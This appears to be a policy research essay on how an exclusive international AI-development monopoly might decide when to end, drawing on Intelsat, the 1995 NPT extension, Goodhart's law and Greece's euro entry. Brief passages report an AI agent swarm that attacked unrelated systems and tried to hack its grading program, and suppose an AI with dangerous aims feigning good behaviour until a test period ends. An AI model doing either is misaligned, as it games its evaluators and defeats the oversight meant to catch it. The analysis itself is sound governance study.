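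This adds a private stake to the earlier rule for weighing premature opening against needless delay, and simplifies the rule in a way that works when catastrophe is far worse than delay. For incumbents, the private gain is negative. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table uses a common benefit of 2 and a loss from catastrophe of 100.

| Party | Private gain from opening | Opens if the risk is below |
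|---|---|---|
| Neutral party | 0 | 2% |
| Excluded state | +1.5 | 3.5% |
| Incumbent with a moderate stake | −1.5 | 0.5% |
| Incumbent whose private loss equals the common benefit | −2 | 0%, so never |
| Incumbent whose private loss exceeds the common benefit | −3 | −1%, so never |

Suppose assessors put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. The neutral party and the excluded state would vote to open. The incumbent with the moderate stake, whose limit is 0.5%, would ask for more research, even though all three accept the estimate and fear the catastrophe equally. If that incumbent says safety requires a 0.5% limit, it is manipulating the criterion, because without its stake it would accept a 2% risk.

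More research could still satisfy this incumbent by bringing the estimate below 0.5%, but it could never satisfy one that stood to lose 2 or more. That government would keep the monopoly even if it knew that wider development was perfectly safe. Whether an incumbent is in this position depends only on whether its private loss is at least as large as its share of the common benefit, and not on the size of the catastrophe, which people argue about most. A payment that offset part of the private loss could bring it below that share.

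The model unrealistically treats each stake as fixed. As AI improved, the common benefit of opening would grow, but so would the income and power from the monopoly. If the monopoly's value grew faster, an incumbent that evidence could have persuaded early on might later be impossible to persuade.

### Ways to put the bar out of reach

A government that openly demanded zero risk would reveal that it wanted to keep the arrangement exclusive. It could make the bar just as unreachable by less obvious methods, all of which also have honest uses.

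Incumbent members could demand proof that no laboratory would ever build a catastrophic system. Tests can lower an estimate of risk but cannot bring it to zero. If a dangerous fault has the same chance of appearing in every independent trial, it takes about 150 trials without a fault to be 95% confident that this chance is below 2%, and about 600 to be equally confident that it is below 0.5%. Real tests of AI would be less informative, since laboratories differ and nobody can run hundreds of trials that risk catastrophe. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that safety tests can separate clearly terrible systems from the rest but usually cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Members might sincerely want a limit of 0.5%, but with tests like these the excluded states would have no practical way to show that they had met it.

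Incumbents can also require experiments that outsiders are not free to run. If independent laboratories must have a record of training frontier models safely, but the agreement forbids them to train any, they can never meet the requirement. Better drafting would not entirely remove this problem, because researchers in the excluded states would still have only weaker systems to study. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after an advanced system first exists, when researchers can study that system directly instead of its predecessors. The ban on outside training has a legitimate purpose, but incumbents that wanted the evidence could let outsiders run the experiments under supervision at the exclusive facility.

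Incumbents could also add conditions whenever the excluded states were about to meet the old ones. The list of conditions that accompanies MIRI's draft treaty is open-ended, so it would allow this. Some additions would be justified. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Amodei gives this incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Drafters who had considered only single models would want, in good faith, to add a condition about swarms. The timing of an addition is a clue to its purpose, since a condition added after a new incident is easier to defend than one added after a successful test.

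More subtly, members could require outsiders to show that they can control systems as capable as the best in existence. The exclusive body would then raise the standard every time it built a better system. If safety methods elsewhere stay two years behind, outsiders will fail every year, even after they have learned to control everything that alarmed the drafters. This can happen unintentionally, as it did when newer models overtook Anthropic's laboratory studies of biological risk. A criterion that named a fixed level of capability, and lifted the ban up to that level, would avoid the problem.

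A consensus rule can keep the monopoly in place even if nobody changes the criterion. Suppose five incumbents would lose 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 from opening, with the other numbers as before. The first four would open at risks below 1.8%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% respectively, and the fifth would never open. If three votes were enough, the group would open once the risk fell below 1%, and if it took four, below 0.5%. Under consensus it would never open, because the fifth member would never agree. Governments have a respectable reason to want consensus, since none of them would like to be outvoted on a risk to its survival. But if exclusivity continues by default, consensus leaves the decision to the member that profits most from the monopoly.

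### Whether temporary restraint would become permanent

A restriction can outlast its purpose even if nobody profits from it. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium on AI development might become a "de facto permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever making it permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. Whenever the launch date arrives, they think "not today" and choose another date.

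Delay could also continue without any such weakness of will. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, they might prefer to wait a few decades, by which time a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement in most circumstances. He is more worried about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. An exclusive arrangement could be both. He adds that permitting AI that meets safety standards might be better in theory than banning it outright, but that in practice it could be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

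Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this fear is misplaced. If the world stopped AI development, she sees little risk that it would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. She thinks they trust the present generation far too much and later ones too little. She admits that she may be missing something, but considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much.

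*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a later post on the same forum, LessWrong, gives an economic reason to disagree with her. It argues that much of the recent progress in AI depends on investors' momentum, and that a pause would scatter the investors, make restarting difficult and probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding.

Grace and wolajacy both write about a general stop, and neither argument applies easily to a monopoly. Grace's argument relies on people wanting AI enough to bring development back. Under an exclusive arrangement, the incumbents would already have advanced AI, and many of the people still waiting for it would live in states without a vote. The slump that wolajacy fears would affect the companies that the ban had shut down, whose staff and investors would have moved on, but not the exclusive body, which would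 keep spending. That might even make the incumbents more willing to open development to others, since they could expect to stay ahead for years afterwards.

Bostrom's worry therefore fits a monopoly better than a general halt, but he describes only a possible mechanism and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Grace's point about later generations still partly applies. A monopoly that lasted for decades would have to survive many changes of government in the incumbent states, and some of those governments might see less to gain from it.

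### Intelsat's economic harm test

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a consortium of states and their telephone authorities that carried calls and television between continents. Some writers propose it as a model for governing AI. Its members had to decide when competitors could enter their market, so its history offers a partial test of the four premises.

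The United States wanted Intelsat, the satellite system it had founded, to be a monopoly. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986), American negotiators proposed that members should neither build nor use any other satellites for international public services. A group led by France objected that a monopoly would intrude on their sovereignty, and complained that too few of Intelsat's contracts went to companies outside the United States. The two sides compromised in Article XIV(d) of the agreement that took effect in 1973. A member could set up a separate system, but first it had to consult Intelsat's assembly "to avoid significant economic harm to the global system of INTELSAT".

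The agreement did not define "significant". When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, had to apply the test in 1985, it found only that the negotiators had chosen the word as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", and that Intelsat had since judged each case on its own facts. JAXA, Japan's space agency, has published extracts from the FCC's order.

The procedure favoured the incumbent. According to Schwartz, the member proposing a new system had to prove that it would do no significant harm. American applications had to reach Intelsat through Comsat, which held the American share in the consortium and was meanwhile urging the FCC to reject two of the would-be competitors. As safeguards, Intelsat had to answer within six months, and its answer was only a recommendation. The United States had indicated that it would not be bound by an unfavourable finding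 if it had met its obligations in good faith.

By the mid-1980s, Intelsat had approved all six separate systems that members had proposed, including one for Europe and one for the Arab states. It judged them leniently, finding no significant harm where the traffic would otherwise have gone by land, where technical obstacles kept it off Intelsat's satellites, or where Intelsat's own service would have cost too much. But these were easy cases because the systems served regions or special purposes and took little business from Intelsat's main routes.

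Five American companies applied to the FCC in 1983 and 1984 to offer satellite service between continents. One of them, PanAmSat, applied in May 1984 and planned to connect the United States with Latin America. Goldschmidt's *The Entry of New Satellite Carriers in International Telecommunications* describes it as the only applicant that designed its service mainly for developing countries. Intelsat claimed that the new companies would cause it significant financial harm. PanAmSat replied that it would take only a small part of Intelsat's traffic.

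Intelsat's management then tried to widen the test. Article XIV(d) also protected direct links between members, and in 1984 the Director General, Richard Colino, proposed to read this clause so broadly that a competitor could fail the test by causing prices to vary in a way that hampered universal connection. He could argue that this protected poor countries, which benefited because Intelsat charged the same price for a given service however much a customer used. A competitor that took the busiest customers could undermine that pricing. The broad reading would also have protected Intelsat's revenue. The governors considered Colino's criteria in June 1985 and did not adopt them.

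The United States, which had founded the Intelsat monopoly, pushed to open it to competition. In November 1984, President Reagan determined that separate systems were in the national interest, and the FCC conditionally approved them the following July. To satisfy the harm test, the government let the newcomers carry television and companies' private communications but forbade them to connect with public telephone and telex networks, which supplied Intelsat's core revenue. Under the order that JAXA reproduces, customers had to set up their office switchboards to block calls to the public network, and a company official had to swear that they had done so.

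The FCC also defined "significant" harm, which the treaty had not done. Harm would count as significant only if Intelsat's expected revenue could not pay its owners even the return on a risk-free investment. Newcomers could easily meet this standard. The US government, which had companies waiting to enter the market, had interpreted the exit criterion for itself.

PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. That December, Johnson (1988), in *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*, noted that customers who once had few alternatives to Intelsat could now use other satellites and fibre-optic cables. During the 1990s, Intelsat's members relaxed the test by presuming that a competitor did no significant harm if its telephone traffic stayed below a set limit, which they then raised. The United States also phased out its own restriction. In its order on foreign satellites, the FCC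 (1997) reported that most major trading nations had made binding commitments to replace telecommunications monopolies with open entry. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and bought PanAmSat in 2006. In 2007 the FCC found the commercial satellite market effectively competitive.

Three of the premises fit this history reasonably well. Intelsat's owners benefited from the monopoly, they had influence over the test, and its management could defend a strict reading on public grounds. But the monopoly ended because Intelsat's most powerful member had companies that wanted to compete. An exclusive AI arrangement would create a similar group of companies, since it would shut down the frontier work of some of the world's richest firms. Governments could weaken the pressure from these companies by making them contractors to the exclusive body, which would give them a share in the monopoly.

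The Intelsat case differs from AI in several ways, most of which suggest that an AI monopoly would be harder to end. PanAmSat could design its satellite, forecast its traffic and submit the figures without Intelsat's permission, whereas an AI laboratory could not lawfully build the system whose safety it had to demonstrate. Intelsat's members could go ahead after an unfavourable finding, but under an AI treaty like MIRI's draft, the ban would continue until the parties agreed to lift it. Intelsat's customers could also communicate by cable, while the AI agreement would leave no other source of frontier systems.

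Intelsat's members were also guarding against a different kind of harm. Article XIV(d) openly protected the monopoly's income, so economists could debate the harm using revenue figures. If the members had let in one competitor too many, Intelsat would have lost money and might have recovered it. The incumbents in an AI agreement would cite a catastrophe that might be irreversible, which is a much better reason for caution and also a much better pretext for protecting a monopoly.

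## Why excluded states might press for a bar that is too low

Excluded states are tempted to press for a bar that is too low because, if exclusivity ended, they would keep the income and military strength from building their own frontier AI, while a catastrophe would hurt everyone. In the private-stakes model, the excluded state favours opening whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 3.5%, while a neutral party favours it only below 2%. If assessors put the risk at 3%, the excluded state expects to gain 0.5 from opening, in the model's units, and each neutral party expects to lose 1. An excluded state that called a 3.5% limit safe enough for everyone would be manipulating the criterion, as would an incumbent that insisted on 0.5%.

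*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar gap in a race between two developers. Each weighs the prize for launching first against only its own damage from a catastrophe, *D*, while a planner acting for both would count 2*D*. A developer may therefore launch at a risk that the planner would reject. In a winner-takes-all race, making the developer liable for at least 2*D* would close the gap, but no company or state could realistically pay that much, and no court would be left to enforce payment after an existential catastrophe. Smaller penalties would still deter developers somewhat. A state that votes to open too early is in much the same position, since it could never compensate the others.

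### Fear of lasting dependence

A government might also accept more risk because it fears what will happen if the monopoly continues. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe this fear among middle powers today, writing as researchers and policy experts rather than for any government. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that other countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If these countries rely on American or Chinese systems, the suppliers can copy their data, withhold the best models or cut off service. If they limit their use, they fall behind economically and militarily.

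The blueprint proposes that "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone, build frontier models together. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, so they want these countries to share the cost. They also want the partnership to commit to responsible development, partly to attract researchers who dislike how companies work. An exclusive arrangement would make this partnership illegal unless it was itself the exclusive body.

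Abecassis and colleagues warn that latecomers face rising barriers as talent leaves and a few owners gain control of computing power. If they are right, an excluded state's private gain from opening shrinks while it waits. Suppose the risk is 2% today and ten years of research would halve it, but by then the state's industry would be too far behind to profit. In the model's units, opening now is worth 1.5 to that state and opening later 1, so it wants to open now. A neutral party would rather wait, because it gains nothing by opening now and 1 by opening later.

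China has objected to exclusive AI groupings in general terms. When reporters asked in November 2026 about a declaration on technology and supply chains that the United States and nine other countries had signed, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Earlier that month, Premier Li Qiang had promised to share knowledge and opposed a "digital iron curtain", Tao and Yin (2026) reported in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary on the declaration, added that China would not surrender control over critical technologies to others.

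These objections concern supply chains and alliances, not a treaty monopoly on frontier development. China might not be an excluded state, since MIRI's draft treaty would give it and the United States the first two seats on the council. In September the Communist Party's main newspaper denied that AI was a monopoly of great powers but also urged the United States to manage AI's risks with China, according to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026). Neither China's statements nor the blueprint shows what evidence of safety any government would accept as grounds for ending a monopoly.

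### Reasons for excluded states to be cautious

Excluded states would suffer from a catastrophe too, and some formal models suggest that fear of one can restrain rivals without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, roughly representing the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause unless their capabilities are too far above the threshold, in which case they race.

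But excluded states would be far behind the exclusive body, which changes their incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and finds that, under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard still expects to gain by racing to close the gap. Both pause if the catastrophe would be severe enough. Shared danger therefore limits how low a bar an excluded state would want, but that state may still want a lower bar than everyone else does.

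Excluded states would have different interests in ending the exclusive arrangement. Many could never compete at the frontier, and a small country gains little from permission to train a model that costs billions of dollars. It might benefit from lower prices if several suppliers competed, but it could lose its guaranteed share of the exclusive body's medicines and other benefits, which private companies would not owe it. If a hostile neighbour could afford to build frontier AI, the small country might want the ban to last as long as possible. The strongest pressure to lift the ban would probably come from the bridge powers.

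A demand for a lower bar may also be correct. If a neutral party would choose a 2% limit and the incumbents insist on 0.5%, an excluded state that asks for 2% is asking for the right limit. It might even ask for 3.5% in the hope of settling at 2%. Outsiders could judge these demands more easily against an agreed limit. The British nuclear industry, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with frontier AI, where developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards but do not define how much risk is tolerable.

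### Bargaining without frontier data

The ban would prevent excluded states from running frontier experiments, so they would have to rely on the incumbents' data and would find it hard to believe bad news. Suppose an excluded state thinks that opening is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that the incumbents are equally likely to be honest or to report danger whatever they find. If the incumbents then report danger, the state should raise its estimate of the chance that opening is dangerous from 50% to only 67%. It could fully believe a report that opening was safe, because only honest incumbents would issue one.

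This distrust would also hurt the incumbents. If they discovered a real danger, the excluded states would not fully believe them and might keep pressing to open the arrangement just when doing so was dangerous. That gives even selfish incumbents a reason to let outside researchers see the evidence.

An excluded state would also find it hard to prove that the bar was too high, because the incumbents could answer any criticism with results that nobody else could check. The state would do better to bargain over things that require no data, such as its vote, its compliance with the ban and the date of the next decision. Honest excluded states would therefore have to use much the same tactics as manipulative ones.

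### Ways to lower the bar

The simplest way to weaken the criteria is to lower a required score, for instance by letting a system pass if it refuses 95% of dangerous requests instead of 99%. A less obvious way is to change the baseline that risk is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many developers now consider marginal risk, the difference between a system's risk and some baseline, but choose different baselines. If the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can grow without anyone noticing. An excluded state could argue that one more laboratory would add only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe to the risk the exclusive body already poses. But if a hundred laboratories each added an independent 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

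Excluded states could also propose that each country certify its own laboratories as safe and that all the others accept the certificate. Governments that dislike foreign inspectors would find this attractive. However, each regulator would then judge companies that its own government wanted to succeed, and a catastrophe could start in whichever country had the weakest checks.

The best current evidence about self-set standards comes from companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored how well AI developers define the risk they are willing to tolerate. Almost all scored below 10%, and the highest, Meta, scored 22%. xAI gave a numerical threshold for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack) but none for losing control of an AI system. National regulators might well do better, since they would not be writing rules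 for themselves.

An excluded state could ask for exclusivity to end on a fixed date, regardless of the evidence. This would stop the incumbents from postponing the decision forever, but the ban would end on schedule even if safety research had failed. A milder version sets a date by which the members must vote on whether to continue.

An excluded government could also use research selectively to argue for a lower bar. It might pay ten groups to test safety methods on freely available models, then publicise only the three studies with reassuring results. Other scientists could check those three but might never hear of the other seven.

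An excluded state could also threaten to leave the agreement or to develop frontier AI covertly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines when the threat of a renewed race can deter a country from breaking a pause. In one scenario, cooperating through a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk of catastrophe, and racing from the start carries 80%. At first, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race against a cheat, so it cannot credibly threaten to restart, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work. But at the model's standard monitoring cost, the agreement can be sustained only until month 10.4.

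In that scenario, a threat to cheat is hardest to counter early on, when cheating would also be most dangerous. Under an exclusive arrangement, the incumbents would be in a stronger position, because their own project would never have stopped and a state that cheated would start far behind it. That advantage could shrink if the incumbents opened development in steps. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* argues that the higher the permitted level of AI, the less time a rule-breaker needs to reach a dangerous level, partly because AI speeds up the research. Each step could therefore make the next threat to cheat more credible.

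### The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members in roughly the way an exclusive AI arrangement would. It lets five states have nuclear weapons, while the others promise not to acquire them. In return, the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. But the states without nuclear weapons mostly want the five to give theirs up, whereas excluded states in an AI agreement might want the technology for themselves.

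The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. After 25 years, its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. According to a 1995 report by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, many states without nuclear weapons believed that periodic decisions on extension and the reviews held every five years were their only leverage over the nuclear powers.

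When members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995, few of the states without nuclear weapons wanted to be free of the ban on acquiring them. A participant told Welsh (1995) that many favoured an "indefinite extension plus", meaning a permanent treaty with firmer commitments to disarm. Indonesia and its allies instead proposed extending the treaty for rolling 25-year periods. Malaysia, one of the allies, said this would in effect make the treaty permanent while giving members a legal basis to keep reviewing the nuclear powers.

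South Africa, which had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before joining the NPT in 1991, was important to the 1995 decision to extend the treaty permanently. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026) recalls from inside the delegation that South African diplomats first recommended extending it for repeated fixed periods, each requiring a positive vote. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them because he thought the treaty too important to put at risk, and proposed disarmament principles to accompany the permanent extension. South Africa gained security from a rule that also bound its neighbours, as some excluded states would under an AI agreement.

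On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Canada's proposal for permanence had 111 sponsors by then. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that several governments questioned this support. Malaysia thought a secret ballot would have gone differently, and Iran said the nuclear powers and their allies had sought support "by any means possible". According to du Preez, many delegations admitted privately that they had signed Canada's list without instructions from their capitals. He cites a survey by two campaign groups that counted 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional permanence and about 92 that preferred something else or were undecided.

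In exchange, the states without nuclear weapons received a package of promises, which NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995) reproduces. Arab states, led by Egypt, had made their agreement depend on progress over Israel's nuclear programme, as the Acronym Institute reported, and they obtained the resolution on the Middle East. Most of the promises remain unfulfilled:

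| Promise in 1995 | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | Opened for signature in 1996 but not in force |
| Immediate talks on a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, with an early conclusion | No treaty |
| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal | Far fewer American and Russian warheads, but no bilateral treaty limiting them |
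| Stronger reviews every five years | No agreed outcome in 2015, 2022 or 2026 |
| Efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone |

The states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to decide again later whether to extend the treaty. The operative text of the decision extends it indefinitely, and the promises appear only in the preamble, so the treaty would continue even if the nuclear powers broke them. Iran nevertheless described the extension as "conditional". Malaysia called the indefinite extension a carte blanche for the nuclear powers, and Nigeria warned that it would remove the urgency from disarmament talks. China, one of the five nuclear powers, said nobody should interpret the decision as perpetuating their prerogative to have nuclear weapons.

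Later judgements of the promises have been mixed, though they did give the other states something to build on. Members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on 22 actions in 2010, according to Kimball and Rydell's *The NPT in 1995* (2020). The reviews then stopped producing agreements. Russia alone blocked the outcome in 2022, whereas several countries were prepared to obstruct agreement in 2026, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). At the 2026 conference the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that the extension had never implied indefinite possession of nuclear weapons and that the failure to disarm was straining the bargain behind the treaty.

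This history is evidence against the simplest version of the argument about excluded states. Most states without nuclear weapons kept a ban on themselves because it made them safer, and few asked for an easier route to the bomb. Excluded states might be less patient about AI, which has far more civilian uses than a nuclear warhead. They would also have learned from 1995 that they can't rely on promises once the leverage that produced them is gone. A government acting in good faith could therefore insist on a fixed end date for an AI monopoly, even though that date would not depend on the safety evidence.

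Du Preez accepts that making the NPT permanent weakened the leverage of states without nuclear weapons, but doubts that fixed periods would have worked better. Under a 25-year rollover, members would have had to agree on a new period at the 2022 conference, during Russia's war in Ukraine. He thinks that might have been impossible. An AI agreement with a fixed end date could expire during a crisis between the great powers, when they would be least able to cooperate on safety.

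## What happens to safety measurements when exit depends on them

If exclusivity ends on a fixed date, nobody has to measure safety to decide when it ends. Most other exit criteria rely on a measurable proxy for safety, and a proxy that works well in research may stop working once a monopoly depends on the result. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his work on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials try to use it for control. Researchers now use the term "Goodhart effect" when a proxy becomes a less useful guide once people select or act on it.

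Nobody has yet run a test that would decide whether an AI monopoly ends. The evidence about what would happen comes from theory, the numerical conditions European states had to meet to join the euro, and current AI rankings.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cannot observe the true goal and so permits whatever scores above a threshold on a proxy. They distinguish four ways this can go wrong: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They do not discuss treaties, but each could make an exit criterion unreliable.

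Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose that a treaty lets the laboratories with the lowest jailbreak success rates resume frontier work, where the rate is the share of attempts in which testers get a protected AI system to give harmful answers. Some of the best scorers will have strong protections, but others will just have had weak testers. As a group, they will do worse when retested. If the real differences between laboratories are about as large as the random errors, a laboratory that scores ten points better than average is probably only about five points better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount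 the score accordingly.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, corrected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, for luck. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked 173 AI models on each sample, and measured how much luck had raised the winner's score. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 percentage points was luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. If a treaty opened development as soon as any system reached a set score, luck alone could cause development to open early, even if nobody cheated and the test questions stayed secret.

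Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy reaches values far outside the range in which people learned what it meant. Suppose an interpretability score measures the share of a model's outputs that researchers can explain from its internal workings. Between 40% and 70%, a higher score may well reflect better understanding. A developer who needs 99% might get there by building models whose everyday behaviour is easy to explain, leaving rare, dangerous behaviour in the unexplained 1%. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. This error is harder to correct than one caused by luck because assessors have no data from the range where the proxy fails, and the ban would stop outsiders from collecting any.

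In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A low count of AI incidents is normally a good sign because safe systems cause few accidents. But governments could also lower the count by keeping AI out of hospitals and banks, which would not make frontier development safer. They might do this for good reasons and without meaning to mislead. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Better policing could therefore more than halve the count even if no laboratory learned to control a more powerful system.

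Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Suppose that exclusivity ends after ten years without a serious failure. A government that wants exclusivity to end will be tempted to classify a failure as minor, and one that wants it to continue can insist that a minor failure restarts the ten years. The AI systems could be adversaries too, because a system with dangerous aims might behave well until the ten years were up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when developers train AI against an imperfect score, judged its models too weak to manipulate the score but suggested that later ones might. The AI swarm that tried to hack its grading program in 2026 is an example of a later system attempting this.

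The harm from manipulating a safety measurement depends on how far the score can diverge from actual safety. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score higher becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between score and goal is very large. If very large gaps are rare, a stricter jailbreak test stops providing information. If a few developers can score almost perfectly with a very dangerous system, making the test stricter increasingly selects for those developers. Nobody knows which case applies to the safety measures now in use.

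### What happens to work that nobody measures

A proxy can also do damage while remaining accurate about what it measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. Because the worker's costs depend only on total effort, the worker responds to higher pay for one task by shifting effort to it from the rest. The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the measured one, and sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

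Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed salary would be better. The model shows that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills well and teachers responded strongly to money.

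Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers. Half work on preventing jailbreaks, and the other half look for signs that models are deceiving their overseers. If the right to build frontier AI depends on the jailbreak rate, managers might move 40 people from the second group to the first. The rate would then fall because the protections had improved, not because anyone had gamed the test. But the laboratory might be less safe overall, because only 10 people would still be looking for deception.

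An exit criterion can't copy the fixed wage, because the end of exclusivity is itself a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only for the first. The parties could apply this by, for example, giving the research on deception to an institute whose budget did not depend on the exit decision. This separation would be less necessary if laboratories fully shared the treaty's aims, because in the model a worker who wants exactly what the employer wants performs best with no incentive pay.

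### A pass mark that rewards gaming

Deliberate gaming adds a further problem, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a safety programme's score equals its true safety plus the points it gains by gaming, and the pass mark is 70. Passing adds 50 to the programme's payoff. Gaming by *g* points subtracts *g*²/8, so each extra point subtracts more than the one before.

Gaming is worthwhile as long as *g*²/8 is no more than 50, which allows up to 20 points. A programme with a true safety of 50 can therefore reach 70 and pass, but it only breaks even. One with a true safety of 60 needs only 10 points, so *g*²/8 is 12.5 and it comes out well ahead.

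Officials who understood this might raise the pass mark to 90. If every programme games, the change restores the standard they intended, because only programmes with a true safety of at least 70 can reach the new mark. If some programmes are honest, the results are perverse:

| True safety | Willing to game? | Highest worthwhile score | Pass mark of 70 | Pass mark of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | 70 | Passes | Fails |
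| 60 | No | 60 | Fails | Fails |
| 70 | Yes | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| 80 | No | 80 | Passes | Fails |

With the higher pass mark, the honest programme at 80 fails while a programme at 70 that games the test passes. The honest programme could also pass if it spent 12.5 on gaming, so it now has a reason to start.

Incumbent members who already want a high pass mark can argue that outsiders inflate their scores and that the mark must rise to compensate. If everyone games the test, they are right. Outsiders would find it hard to show how many programmes were honest, so incumbents could use one exposed cheat to justify a stricter mark for all. Incumbents who profit from the monopoly would then have little reason to make the test harder to game. Excluded states, unable to reach the higher mark honestly, would have more reason to cheat, and each new case would support the incumbents' argument.

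The problem also grows with the value of passing, *V*, because gaming is worthwhile for up to √(8*V*) points. At a value of 200, that is 40 points, and the mark would have to be 110 to keep out programmes with a true safety below 70. If the scale stops at 100, even requiring a perfect score would admit a programme whose true safety was 60. Raising the cost of gaming works better. If the cost were *g*²/2 and passing were again worth 50, gaming would be worthwhile for at most ten points, and a mark of 80 would restore the standard without failing the honest programme at 80.

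### Greece's entry to the euro

European states that wanted to adopt the euro had to meet published criteria, including two on government borrowing. The annual deficit was not supposed to exceed 3% of GDP, and total debt was not supposed to exceed 60% unless it was "sufficiently diminishing and approaching the reference value at a satisfactory pace".

Greece reported a deficit of about 10% of GDP for 1995 and only 1.6% for 1999. The other governments accepted that it had met the criteria, and it joined in January 2001. In November 2004, Eurostat (2004), the European Union's statistical office, published very different figures:

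| Year | Deficit first reported (% of GDP) | Deficit after the 2004 revision (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.4, then 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.6, then 1.8 | 3.4 |

According to BBC News' *Greece warned on false euro data*, the revisions for 1997 to 2003 averaged 2.1% of GDP and put the deficit above 3% in every year.

Counting military equipment that earlier figures had left out added 0.86 percentage points to Greece's 1999 deficit. Payments to state-owned companies, which Greece had recorded as investments but Eurostat counted as spending, added another 0.73 points. Either correction alone would have left the deficit below 3%. Smaller items, one of which lowered the deficit, made up the rest of the revision.

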